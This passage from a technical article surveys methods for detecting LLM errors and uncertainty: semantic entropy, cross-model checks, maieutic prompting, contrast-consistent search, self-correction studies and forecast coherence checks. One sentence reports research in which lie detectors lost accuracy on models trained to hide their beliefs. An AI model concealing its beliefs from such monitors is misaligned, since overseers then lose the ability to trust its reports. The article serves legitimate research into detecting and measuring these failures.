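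The most obvious probability to use is the share of replies that agree, which would give Canberra 60%. Ding (2026) tested this in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. With 50 samples per question, GPT-4.1's most common answer made up 89% of the replies on average but was right only 48% of the time, and the ECE was 0.41. A smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, had an ECE of 0.22 when it reasoned step by step. These shares measure how consistent the model is, so a developer would have to correct them using marked answers before treating them as probabilities.

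The same correction works for entropy. A developer collects questions like the ones users will ask, marks the model's answers, and records how often answers at each level of entropy were right. To set an abstention threshold, she picks a cut-off and measures the error rate below it. Suppose 600 of 1,000 marked questions have an entropy below 0.5, and the model got 30 of those wrong. The error rate is 5%, but with only 600 questions the true rate could plausibly be between about 3.5% and 7%. If she tried many cut-offs and kept the one that looked best, 5% is probably too optimistic, and she should test it on fresh questions. The estimate also fails if users start asking about something else. Semantic entropy can rank answers without marked examples, but estimating the error rate requires them. The same limitation applies to the check OpenAI used in its later scoring experiments, which takes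 less compute because it compares only two answers.

If the model gives the same wrong answer to a question every time, the semantic entropy is zero, so the error passes even the strictest threshold a developer can set.

### When the model repeats its error

The main objection to the method is that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception in training. Farquhar's team acknowledged this limitation, and Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much it matters in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted a wrong answer as a consistent error if it was the model's most probable answer and 15 sampled answers all meant the same thing. They then tested how well several signals separated right answers from consistent errors, and right answers from other errors. The table gives the average AUROC over four small models and two question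 sets.

| Signal | Errors that vary | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the model's activations | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy nearly follows from its definition, since consistent errors have almost no entropy and some right answers have more. The other signals also got worse, which is more informative. P(True) beat semantic entropy on consistent errors, possibly because the model has to judge the answer instead of producing it again.

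Larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many consistent ones as smaller models, or slightly more. Consistent errors are therefore likely to make up a growing share of the total as models improve. Other measurements suggest that they are already common:

- In the test by Meyer and colleagues, all three further answers repeated the error in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight.
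- GPT-4.1's answers on GPQA reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of Ding's results, and 48% of those were wrong. Some of the questions appear to have faulty answer keys, which inflates this figure.
- *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that over 68% of one group of confident errors persisted through ten more samples. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.95, agreement had an AUROC of only about 0.52 to 0.54 in two small models.

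Repeated answers on multiple-choice tests agree partly because models tend to choose options in certain positions. When Ding shuffled the options in 48 of the questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its most common answer kept the same content in only 35% of cases.

Reasoning before answering seems to make errors more repetitive. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3, a model whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing anything else. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model, reasoning raised the probability of a match from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA and from 0.30 to 0.49 on a set of mathematics problems. But it also reduced the share of problems on which the model was wrong more than half the time, from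 37% to 14% on average. Reasoning therefore leaves fewer errors, but repeated sampling is probably worse at exposing them.

### Reducing the cost

Sampling ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as sampling one. Grouping them requires at most 45 comparisons, each in both directions, but the entailment model is small, and each new answer has to be compared with only one member of each group. Long texts require much more computation. The biography test took 18 extra answers per claim, or about 130 per biography. SelfCheckGPT needed 20 extra passages and about 160 ChatGPT judgements for a typical passage of eight sentences. With only four extra passages, its correlation with the human ratings fell only from 0.78 to 0.76, so the other 16 added little.

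*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids sampling after training by using a linear probe to predict semantic entropy from the activations behind a single answer. It finds that this prediction is possible even before the model writes its first word. These probes also worked better on unfamiliar questions than probes trained directly on right and wrong answers. However, a probe that accurately predicts semantic entropy will also give a low score to an error the model always repeats.

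For questions about a supplied text, Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, look for three directions in the model's activations rather than trying to reproduce entropy. The directions correspond to whether the model relies on the text, understands it and answers honestly. Computing an uncertainty score from them takes three simple vector multiplications and no extra answers. The score beat sampling-based methods by up to 16 points on a measure of how well a score selects answers to reject, but it requires a small number of labeled examples.

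### Comparing different models

A different model may not share an error that one model always repeats. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. They therefore ran the first model's answer through a second model and combined a probe on the second model's activations with the original probe. This raised the average AUROC on consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86, as the table shows.

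Some of the gain may come from using a stronger model. When Llama 3.1 70B checked the answers of Qwen2.5 7B on science questions, its probe scored 0.874 alone and 0.879 combined with the original probe, which therefore added almost nothing. A developer with access to the larger model might do better to have it answer the questions. A weaker checker provides better evidence that comparing models helps. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.813 alone and the original probe scored 0.825, but together they reached 0.845.

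Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, need neither activations nor marked answers. They sample two answers from each of five similar-sized models instead of ten from one, so the number of answers stays the same. Their score adds two quantities:

total uncertainty = disagreement within the model + (similarity within the model − similarity to other models)

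If a model always gives the same answer, the first term is zero. But if the other models answer differently, the term in brackets is large, and the answer still gets a high uncertainty score. Among the 5% of answers that a model gave most consistently, other models disagreed significantly more with the wrong ones than with the right ones. The method helped most on tasks with a single correct answer.

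A second model can also check an answer without writing one of its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable the first model's answer is according to the second. On MMLU, this predicted errors better than the first model's own entropy for 12 of 15 pairs of models. The SelfCheckGPT team had earlier tried something similar on GPT-3's biographies, but got poor results and blamed differences in writing style between models. Style matters much less for a multiple-choice answer, which may explain the better results on MMLU.

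All these methods fail if the models make the same error. Ding looked at questions that both GPT-4.1 and one of three Claude models got wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option as GPT-4.1 on 10 of 15 such questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of 14, about twice what chance would predict. Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 6 of 12, which was not statistically significantly more than chance. GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models were wrong on six of the 46 questions. These results are compatible with the 9.6% overlap that Tan's team found, because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, and each question had just three wrong options. But they do make agreement between companies' models weaker evidence than it looks.

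## Maieutic prompting, or assuming a claim true and then false

Repeated sampling misses an error that a model makes every time, because the question never changes. Another approach is to change the assumption behind the question. In *Maieutic Prompting* (2022), Jung, Welleck and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had GPT-3 explain why a claim was true, then why it was false, and worked out which explanations were most consistent with each other. They named the method after Socrates' way of questioning people to expose contradictions in their beliefs.

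GPT-3 contradicted itself often. It answered "True" to "One is a number that comes before zero" and also to "One is a number that comes after zero". It sometimes rejected an explanation it had just written. A single "True" from GPT-3 was therefore weak evidence that a claim was true, or even that GPT-3 would answer "False" to the opposite claim.

### Building the tree

The method handles claims that are either true or false, and builds a tree of explanations under each one:

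1. A program gives GPT-3 the claim followed by "True, because", then the claim followed by "False, because", and GPT-3 completes both. For "War cannot have a tie", the first completion was that a war always has a victor and a loser.
2. The program asks GPT-3 whether each explanation is true, and whether its negation is true. It can write the negation by putting "It is wrong to say that" in front.
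3. If GPT-3 accepts one and rejects the other, the branch ends there. If it gives the same verdict on both, the program treats the explanation as a new claim and returns to the first step.
4. After two levels the program stops, and removes any branch that doesn't end in a statement GPT-3 judges consistently.
5. A solver chooses the combination of truth values that best fits the statements that remain.

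The solver needs to know how much each piece of evidence counts. The belief weight measures how strongly GPT-3 prefers a statement to its negation:

belief weight = [P("True" for the statement) − P("True" for the negation)] ÷ [P("True" for the statement) + P("True" for the negation)]

If "True" gets a probability of 0.9 for the statement and 0.2 for its negation, the weight is 0.7 ÷ 1.1, or 0.64.

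The consistency weight measures how closely an explanation is tied to the answer it is meant to support:

consistency weight = P(explanation, given the answer) ÷ [P(explanation, given the answer) + P(explanation, given the opposite answer)]

If GPT-3 is three times as likely to write an explanation after "False, because" as after "True, because", the weight is 0.75.

### Captain Kirk and Star Wars

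One of the paper's examples is the claim that Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars. After "False, because", GPT-3 wrote that Captain Kirk is a character in Star Trek. The rest of this tree and all the numbers are invented to show how the solver works.

| Explanation | What it supports | "True" for it and for its negation | Belief weight | Consistency weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Kirk is a character in Star Trek | The claim is false | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
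| B. Kirk commands the Rebel fleet | The claim is true | 0.7 and 0.6 | none | 0.60 |
| C. Kirk is the captain of a starship | B is true | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| D. Admiral Ackbar commands the Rebel fleet | B is false | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

GPT-3 outputs "true" for both B and its negation, so B gets no belief weight and the program prompts GPT-3 for reasons for and against B, which produces C and D. Each belief weight counts towards the total if the solver marks the statement true. Each consistency weight counts unless the solver marks an explanation true but marks what it supports false.

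No combination satisfies every constraint, because C supports B and D opposes B. If the claim is false, the best combination is to accept A, C and D and reject B. This breaks only the link from C to B, so the total is 4.44 − 0.55 = 3.89. If the claim is true, the best combination is to reject A and D, for a total of 3.30. The verdict is "False" because its total is higher.

For its main results, the team replaced the consistency weights with a small separate model that judged whether any two statements in the tree supported or contradicted each other. Each judgement had a weight of 1. The model also let the solver compare explanations from different branches, such as A and B.

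### Accuracy, and where it came from

Jung and colleagues tested the method on three sets of true-or-false questions. Com2Sense and CSQA 2.0 test common sense, and CREAK combines common sense with facts about particular things, such as the claim that Harry Potter can teach how to fly on a broomstick. The table compares the method's accuracy on the development questions with that of a rival method. For CSQA 2.0 and CREAK, the table shows the strongest rival.

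| Test | Standard prompting | Rival method | Maieutic prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Com2Sense | 58.1% | 61.4% (self-consistency) | 72.5% |
| CSQA 2.0 | 54.1% | 60.8% (self-consistency) | 69.5% |
| CREAK | 60.3% | 75.4% (generated knowledge) | 85.2% |

Self-consistency takes a majority vote over many sampled answers. Generated knowledge prompting has the model write relevant facts before it answers. Both used 20 samples per question, more than the 18 explanations in the largest possible tree. The team tuned its settings on these questions, which can inflate the scores, but accuracy on the separate test questions was similar (75.0%, 68.3% and 85.3%). On a fourth set, StrategyQA, which requires several steps of reasoning, maieutic prompting scored 60.7%, only 2.5 points more than ordinary step-by-step prompting.

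The team also tested the method on Com2Sense with parts removed. When GPT-3 wrote explanations without an assumed answer, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 68.4%. Replacing the separate model with the consistency weights lowered accuracy to 65.6%. A tree with a single level of explanations scored 61.3%, about the same as self-consistency, and a third level added nothing. Assuming the claim true and then false therefore helped by about four points, but most of the gain seems to have come from examining the explanations.

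Maieutic prompting outputs a true-or-false verdict, not a calibrated probability. A belief weight depends only on the ratio of two probabilities, so 0.45 and 0.10 give the same weight, 0.64, as 0.9 and 0.2. That weight doesn't mean the statement has a 64% chance of being true. The gap between the two totals, 0.59 in the Kirk example, might work as a confidence score if someone fitted it to answers marked right or wrong, but the benchmark results cover only accuracy.

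Like semantic entropy, the method can miss errors that a model makes consistently. If GPT-3 labels a common misconception true and its negation false, the branch ends and the misconception gets a high weight.

*Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, classifies maieutic prompting as a remedy for models that break simple implications, such as accepting that a material is iron but denying that it is metal. Newer models still have trouble with negation. The probabilities a model gives to a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that the sum was off by about 0.29 on average for Qwen3.8-27B and by only 0.06 for another system, Jev.

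### Looking for consistency inside the model

Maieutic prompting checks a model's answers for consistency. Seven months after that method was published, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for consistency in a model's activations instead, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They hoped to find what the model had learned was true, even when its output was false.

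Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's activations for both, then subtracts the average for all the "Yes" texts from one and the average for all the "No" texts from the other, so that the words "Yes" and "No" themselves matter less. A linear probe converts each result into a probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimize

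loss = [P(yes) + P(no) − 1]² + [the smaller of P(yes) and P(no)]²

averaged over all the questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5 and 0.5, but then the second term is 0.25. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 give a loss of 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, and 0.95 and 0.05 give only 0.0025. Nothing in the formula refers to the right answers, so the probe needs no marked examples.

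On ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for favouring one option, and a probe trained on labelled answers reached 83.7%. The team also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. Accuracy for UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one model, because the misleading prompts barely affected most of the others.

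The loss also can't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". A consistent probe that labels every true statement false has the same loss as one that labels them all correctly. Burns and colleagues scored the probe using whichever interpretation was more accurate, which requires answers already marked true or false. They also describe a way to choose the interpretation without marked answers, in principle.

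### Consistent features that are not beliefs

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the loss doesn't single out truth, because a probe can get a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text if the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero.

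The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so the team tried to produce one. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. Probes on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of them separated the two added words perfectly. In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. With an instruction-trained model, the effect was clear only when Alice repeated her view emphatically.

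Schouten and Bloem (2025) help explain this in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*. They trained probes on Llama 2 7B using only one of the two loss terms at a time. On Amazon reviews, the second term alone gave 94% accuracy, as good as the full loss. The first term, which concerns negation and motivated the method, was less important, giving 67% alone. The second term pushes the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. Truth is often such a direction when the two texts differ only in their answer, but the words "Banana" and "Shed" can create a direction with even more variation.

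The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann raised a related objection in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They found that this probe and one from another team failed to generalize in very basic ways, and argued that such methods would be unlikely to find beliefs even if models have them. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they argue that a belief should be coherent as well as accurate, but accept that coherence comes in degrees and that people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. Their other two criteria are whether the model uses the representation and whether the representation works the same way across subjects. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) tests all four criteria and reports more favourable results. Large models did well on accuracy, and changing the activations reliably changed what the models did next, but coherence was only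 moderate.

Consistency can also be used to train models. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) searched for a way to label claims true or false so that a pretrained model could predict each label from the others. The labels also had to follow simple rules, such as that two different answers to the same question can't both be right. Training on these labels worked as well as training on the correct labels for TruthfulQA and for checking solutions to school mathematics problems. The method failed when the researchers secretly defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, because the model had not learned to group poems that way.

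The secret rule about the sun is artificial, but similar failures occur with ordinary text. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several methods of this kind. Most lost over 10 points of accuracy on mathematics when the prompt said a character agreed with one solution. When the team asked which political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgements, which have no settled answer, as about mathematics. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, similarly found that lie detectors lost much of their accuracy on models trained to hide what they believed, except for one detector that read the models' written reasoning.

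### Asking which step is wrong

A model can also assume that its own reasoning contains an error. In *Counterfactual Self-Questioning for Stable Policy Optimization in Language Models*, Parab (2026) trains small models this way on mathematics problems. The model first solves a problem step by step. A second prompt presents the solution as another model's work and tells the model to find the earliest step likely to be wrong, ask "What if this step is wrong?", and describe how the reasoning would change. A third prompt tells the model to check the explanation and, if the explanation is wrong, solve the problem differently. The program repeats this to get one to three alternative solutions.

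Each solution then gets a reward of 1 if its answer is right, plus 0.7 if it corrects a wrong first answer, and loses 0.2 if it changes the problem or breaks the format. Training makes solutions with above-average rewards for their group more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Suppose the first answer is wrong, one alternative is right and the other is wrong. The rewards are 0, 1.7 and 0, with an average of 0.57, so the right alternative is 1.13 above average and the other two solutions are 0.57 below.

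In the abstract, Parab reports gains of 6.7 to 12.4 points over ordinary step-by-step prompting. The detailed results, all on GSM8K, show much smaller ones:

| Model | Alternative solutions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B | 2 | 8.4% | 10.8% | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | 33.1% | 35.6% | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 | 32.6% | 33.4% | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 59.7% | 59.9% | 0.2 |

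The gain for Mathstral 7B, a model specialized in mathematics, was also 0.2 points.

It isn't clear how much of even these gains comes from the self-questioning. One passage describes the baseline as the same training without the critiques, which would be a good control. Another describes it as plain prompting with no reinforcement learning. If the second description is right, ordinary training on the same problems might have helped just as much, since the reward uses the correct answers.

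The critiques did contain useful information. With one critique, the model identified the first wrong step 58% of the time. With two, at least one critique identified it 74% of the time, but with three this fell to 69%, and the critiques often contradicted each other. Parab acknowledges that the critiques are sometimes based on errors that don't exist, which is a risk when the prompt suggests that there is an error.

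### Correcting answers without outside information

Asking a model to look for errors won't make it more accurate if it changes right answers to wrong ones as often as it corrects wrong ones. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* by having models answer a question, review the answer and answer again without outside help. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. With GPT-4 Turbo, even a neutral instruction to assume that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect" lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 91.5% to 88.0%.

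Earlier studies had reported large improvements, but some of them used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. With this help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. Guessing with the same help would do nearly as well. Each question has five options, so replacing each wrong answer with a random untried option, for up to two rounds, would fix half the errors on average and raise the score to about 88%.

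Other gains disappeared when the comparison was fair. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debating each problem scored 83.0% on GSM8K using nine responses, but a majority vote over nine separate responses scored 88.2%. In a writing task, revision had helped mainly because the first prompt left out some of the instructions. When Huang and colleagues included them from the start, the first attempt scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

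The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* found no earlier work in which prompting a model for feedback on its own answers had succeeded on general tasks. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, or after large-scale training in self-correction.

Whether revision helps depends partly on how good the first answers are. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the formula

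change in accuracy = (share wrong at first × recovery rate) − (share right at first × harm rate)

where the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the rates were 35.0% and 19.1%. Only 17.4% of its first answers were right, so accuracy rose by about 25.5 points. With the same rates, a model that was right 90% of the time at first would lose nearly 14 points, and the break-even point is about 65%. Llama's first score was also oddly low. A slightly older Llama model of the same size solved 54.8% of such problems step by step in the experiments by Leng and colleagues, even before preference training. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from a poor first prompt, as in the writing task.

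Across 29 open models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no questions about a passage, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Zhang also compared five instructions on the passage questions, and all of them lowered accuracy on average. The neutral instruction lowered it least, while more forceful instructions to switch answers changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

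Revision works much better when the model can check an answer against explicit conditions. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. A second attempt raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. Revision turned right answers into wrong ones in at most 2.1% of all cases.

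Questions of fact usually have no such conditions. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 11% correctly at first and 13.5% after revision, a difference that was not statistically significant. When revising, it changed more than three-quarters of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected about as many wrong ones, much as if it had guessed again.

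## Adding a hypothetical answer or premise to the question

If a model gives 50% to each of two answers, it may be missing a fact, or the question may depend on chance. Repeated sampling can't separate the two cases, because the answers split about evenly in both. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) tried to separate them in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* by showing the model a possible answer and measuring whether its prediction shifted. Unlike maieutic prompting, which needed GPT-3 to write reasons for and against a claim, this test uses only the model's token probabilities.

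### Showing the model a candidate answer

Take the unfinished sentence "Vänern is the largest lake in". The test has four steps:

1. A program collects the model's most probable next tokens, say "Sweden" and "Finland".
2. It writes out the sentence with one of these candidates at the end, adds a marker for the start of a new document, and repeats the unfinished sentence.
3. The model predicts the next token again.
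4. The program does the same for each candidate and keeps the lowest entropy among the new predictions. The calculation is the same as for semantic entropy, but over tokens instead of meanings.

If the model hasn't learned where Vänern is, a document that puts it in Finland is useful evidence and should sharply raise the probability of "Finland". After just "Vänern is", the next word could be "a", "the" or "located". One writer's choice of "a" is weak evidence of what the next writer will choose, so the prediction should hardly change. A model can learn this difference in training because documents tend to agree on facts and vary in wording, so copying from an earlier document improves its predictions of facts much more than its predictions of wording.

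Ahdritz and colleagues first checked that a model can learn to copy selectively. They trained a small language model, with about 100 million parameters, on artificial questions whose answers were 0 or 1. Each question's first digit showed which of two types it was. Questions of one type had a fixed answer, which the team chose at random at the start, and questions of the other type got a new random answer every time. The training prompts sometimes contained the same question twice, so the model had chances to copy.

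In the published examples, the model began by giving about equal probability to 0 and 1, both for questions with a fixed answer and for those with a random one. When the team gave it the question along with an answer, the model raised its probability for that answer if the question was fixed, and kept the probabilities about equal if it was random. It shifted towards wrong answers as readily as right ones. A shift therefore suggests that the model lacks the answer, but doesn't show which answer is correct.

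Ordinary text has no digit that marks the type of uncertainty, so the team used a larger model's predictions in place of the truth. They took Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended and looked for tokens where the predictions of LLaMA 7B, a Meta model from 2023, were uncertain. If LLaMA 30B or 65B gave a nearly certain prediction for the same token, they attributed the small model's uncertainty to missing knowledge. If the larger model's prediction was about as uncertain, they attributed it to chance.

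The test separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71. Using the small model's original entropy instead gave only 0.52 to 0.56, partly because the team had chosen tokens with similar entropy. When LLaMA 30B was the smaller model and 65B the larger, the test's AUROC was 0.61. In a separate comparison, leaving out the marker for a new document reduced the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56. The test failed on Pythia, another family of open models, with an AUROC of 0.53 or 0.54.

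These results are modest. A linear probe on the small model's activations did far better, at 0.93 to 0.94, but it needs a larger model to label its training examples, while the candidate test needs no training. The labels are also imperfect, because if neither model has learned when a village was founded, both will give uncertain answers, and the team's rule will treat the date as a matter of chance even though it is a settled fact.

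### Predicting pairs of answers

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) work out mathematically how much a model's prediction should shift when it sees another answer to the same question, and train models to make shifts of that size. Each training question comes with two independent answers, for example from two experts. The model predicts the first answer, then sees it and predicts the second. A student who knows the material gains nothing by looking at a neighbour's paper. Likewise, the more the first answer helps the model, the more the model didn't know.

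For a yes-or-no question, let θ be the true probability that an expert answers "yes". Given θ, the two answers are independent, so the probability of two yeses is θ². The model may not know θ, because it can't tell this question apart from others with different values. A calibrated model then gives the averages over all the questions it confuses:

P(yes) = average of θ

P(yes, yes) = average of θ²

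epistemic variance = P(yes, yes) − P(yes)²

The last line is the variance of θ, which measures how far the true probability typically lies from the model's estimate. The table applies it to three cases in which the model gives "yes" a probability of 50%. For the coins, "yes" means heads.

| What the model faces | Possible values of θ | P(yes, yes) | Epistemic variance | P(second yes) after seeing a yes |
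|---|---|---|---|---|
| A settled fact it doesn't know | 0 or 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 100% |
| A coin biased 80–20, direction unknown | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 68% |
| A coin it knows to be fair | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 50% |

For the settled fact, the two experts always agree, so the probability that both say yes is the same as the probability that the first does, 0.50. The variance is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25. Two tosses of a fair coin both come up heads a quarter of the time, so the variance is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

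The same quantity can be written as

epistemic variance = P(yes) × [P(second yes, after seeing a yes) − P(yes)].

The bracketed term is the shift that Ahdritz and colleagues were looking for. Sampling an ordinary model twice can't produce it, because the samples are independent and the probability of two yeses is always P(yes)². The model has to make the second prediction with the first answer in its input.

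If the model is calibrated on pairs, Johnson and colleagues can put limits on its errors. For example, if it gives many coins a 50% chance of heads with an epistemic variance of at most 0.0005, at least 95% of those coins must have a true chance of heads between 40% and 60%.

For longer answers they use a ratio:

confidence = P(answer) ÷ P(same answer, after seeing it once).

The division corrects for the effect of paraphrases on token probability. In one experiment, a small model learned to make true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number" or "Sure, that's six". For the 2,506th digit, which it had not learned, it gave "That's an even number" a probability of about 2.5%, which rose to 4.8% after the sentence had appeared once. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a ratio of 0.53. "Sure, that's six" rose from 0.8% to 3.2%, a ratio of 0.25. If the model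 had learned the digit, the earlier appearance of a true statement about it would have changed that statement's probability little, and the ratio would have been close to 1.

Johnson and colleagues prove that, for a calibrated model, the share of answers the experts would never give is at most 1 minus the average confidence. The statements about π mostly stayed within this limit. Rejecting low-confidence statements left no more false ones than grouping repeated answers by meaning did. However, the ratio sometimes exceeded 1, which can't happen in a calibrated model, and in rare cases it reached about 10,000 when the first answer was garbled.

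They also tested the method on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people, so the true spread of answers was known. The best pair-trained network estimated an average epistemic variance of 0.054, and the actual figure was 0.052. An ensemble, which measures disagreement among eight separately trained networks, estimated 0.014 when the actual figure was 0.053. An ensemble can underestimate this variance because networks trained on the same data can agree while missing the same pattern.

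The method needs two independent answers to every training question, and ordinary web text rarely supplies such pairs. Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting them for post-training, but their language experiments used small models and artificial tasks. The epistemic variance also measures how far the model's predictions are from the answers people supplied, and those people may be wrong. If they all share a misconception that the model has learned, the model already predicts the second answer and the epistemic variance is zero.

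### Conditional checks on forecasts

A hypothetical premise can also test whether a model's probabilities fit together. Let A be "the central bank cuts interest rates this spring" and B be "house prices rise this year". The probability of both should be

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B given A, and 0.4 for both A and B. The first two multiply to 0.3, so at least one of the three is wrong. Each number looks reasonable alone, but the conflict can be found before anyone knows whether A or B is true.

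If the model bought and sold bets at these prices, a bettor could make $0.10 from it whatever happened. She would pay $0.50 for a ticket that returns $1 if A and B both happen, nothing if only A happens, and her $0.50 if A doesn't happen. She would also sell the model a ticket for $0.40 that pays $1 if A and B both happen, and buy one for $0.30 that pays $0.50 if A happens.

| Outcome | Ticket on B given A | Ticket sold on both | Half ticket on A | Total |
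|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +$0.50 | −$0.60 | +$0.20 | +$0.10 |
| A without B | −$0.50 | +$0.40 | +$0.20 | +$0.10 |
| No A | $0 | +$0.40 | −$0.30 | +$0.10 |

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) measures incoherence by this kind of guaranteed profit. It assumes a market whose prices adjust as people trade, so the amounts are different. A set of forecasts fails if the profit is at least 0.01, about what a bettor could make from a model that gave two rival parties 50% and 60% chances of winning the same election. The interest-rate example comes to about 0.011 and would narrowly fail.

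The team applied ten such checks to models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model. They asked the model each question separately. The questions came from news articles and the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and their answers all became known after the models' training data ended.

Models that did worse on the conditional check also made worse forecasts. The correlation between incoherence and the Brier score was 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions from the news. The error rate on part of MMLU, a general measure of ability, predicted forecasting skill less well, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. The simpler check that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 100% had correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. One reason may be that a model can pass the simpler check by answering 50% to everything,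 which fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

These correlations compare whole models, so they don't show that a particular incoherent forecast is more likely to be wrong. The team tested few models, and better models may be better at both tasks. Another check that used hypothetical premises compared P(A) with the average of P(A|B) and P(A|not-B), weighted by the probability of B. This check's correlations on the profit measure were only 0.20 and −0.11, so conditional questions don't always give a useful signal.

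Even o1-mini often failed the conditional check, on 41% of the sets from forecasting sites and 66% of those from the news. Paleka and colleagues then tried repairing forecasts from GPT-4o mini by moving related probabilities to the nearest consistent values. This made the forecasts more consistent on the check used for the repair, but didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks. In the example, the repair would move all three numbers a little, even if only the 0.4 was wrong.

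### Whether models reason from the premise

The candidate test, pair prediction and conditional checks all depend on a model correctly using a statement that may be false. The model can fail by ignoring the statement and falling back on what it learned in training. It can also fail by letting the statement affect its answers after the supposition no longer applies.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, found that early chatbots often failed in the first way. They gave GPT-4 familiar tasks with one rule changed. One task was addition in base 9, where the digits stop at 8, so 14 + 15 is 30. In another, GPT-4 had to judge whether a conclusion followed from premises that the team had rewritten to contradict common sense.

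| Task for GPT-4 | Usual version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, direct answer | 100% (base 10) | 23.4% (base 9) |
| Two-digit addition, step by step | 98.2% (base 10) | 38.6% (base 9) |
| Logic, direct answer | 93.8% | 74.1% |
| Logic, step by step | 98.8% | 82.7% |

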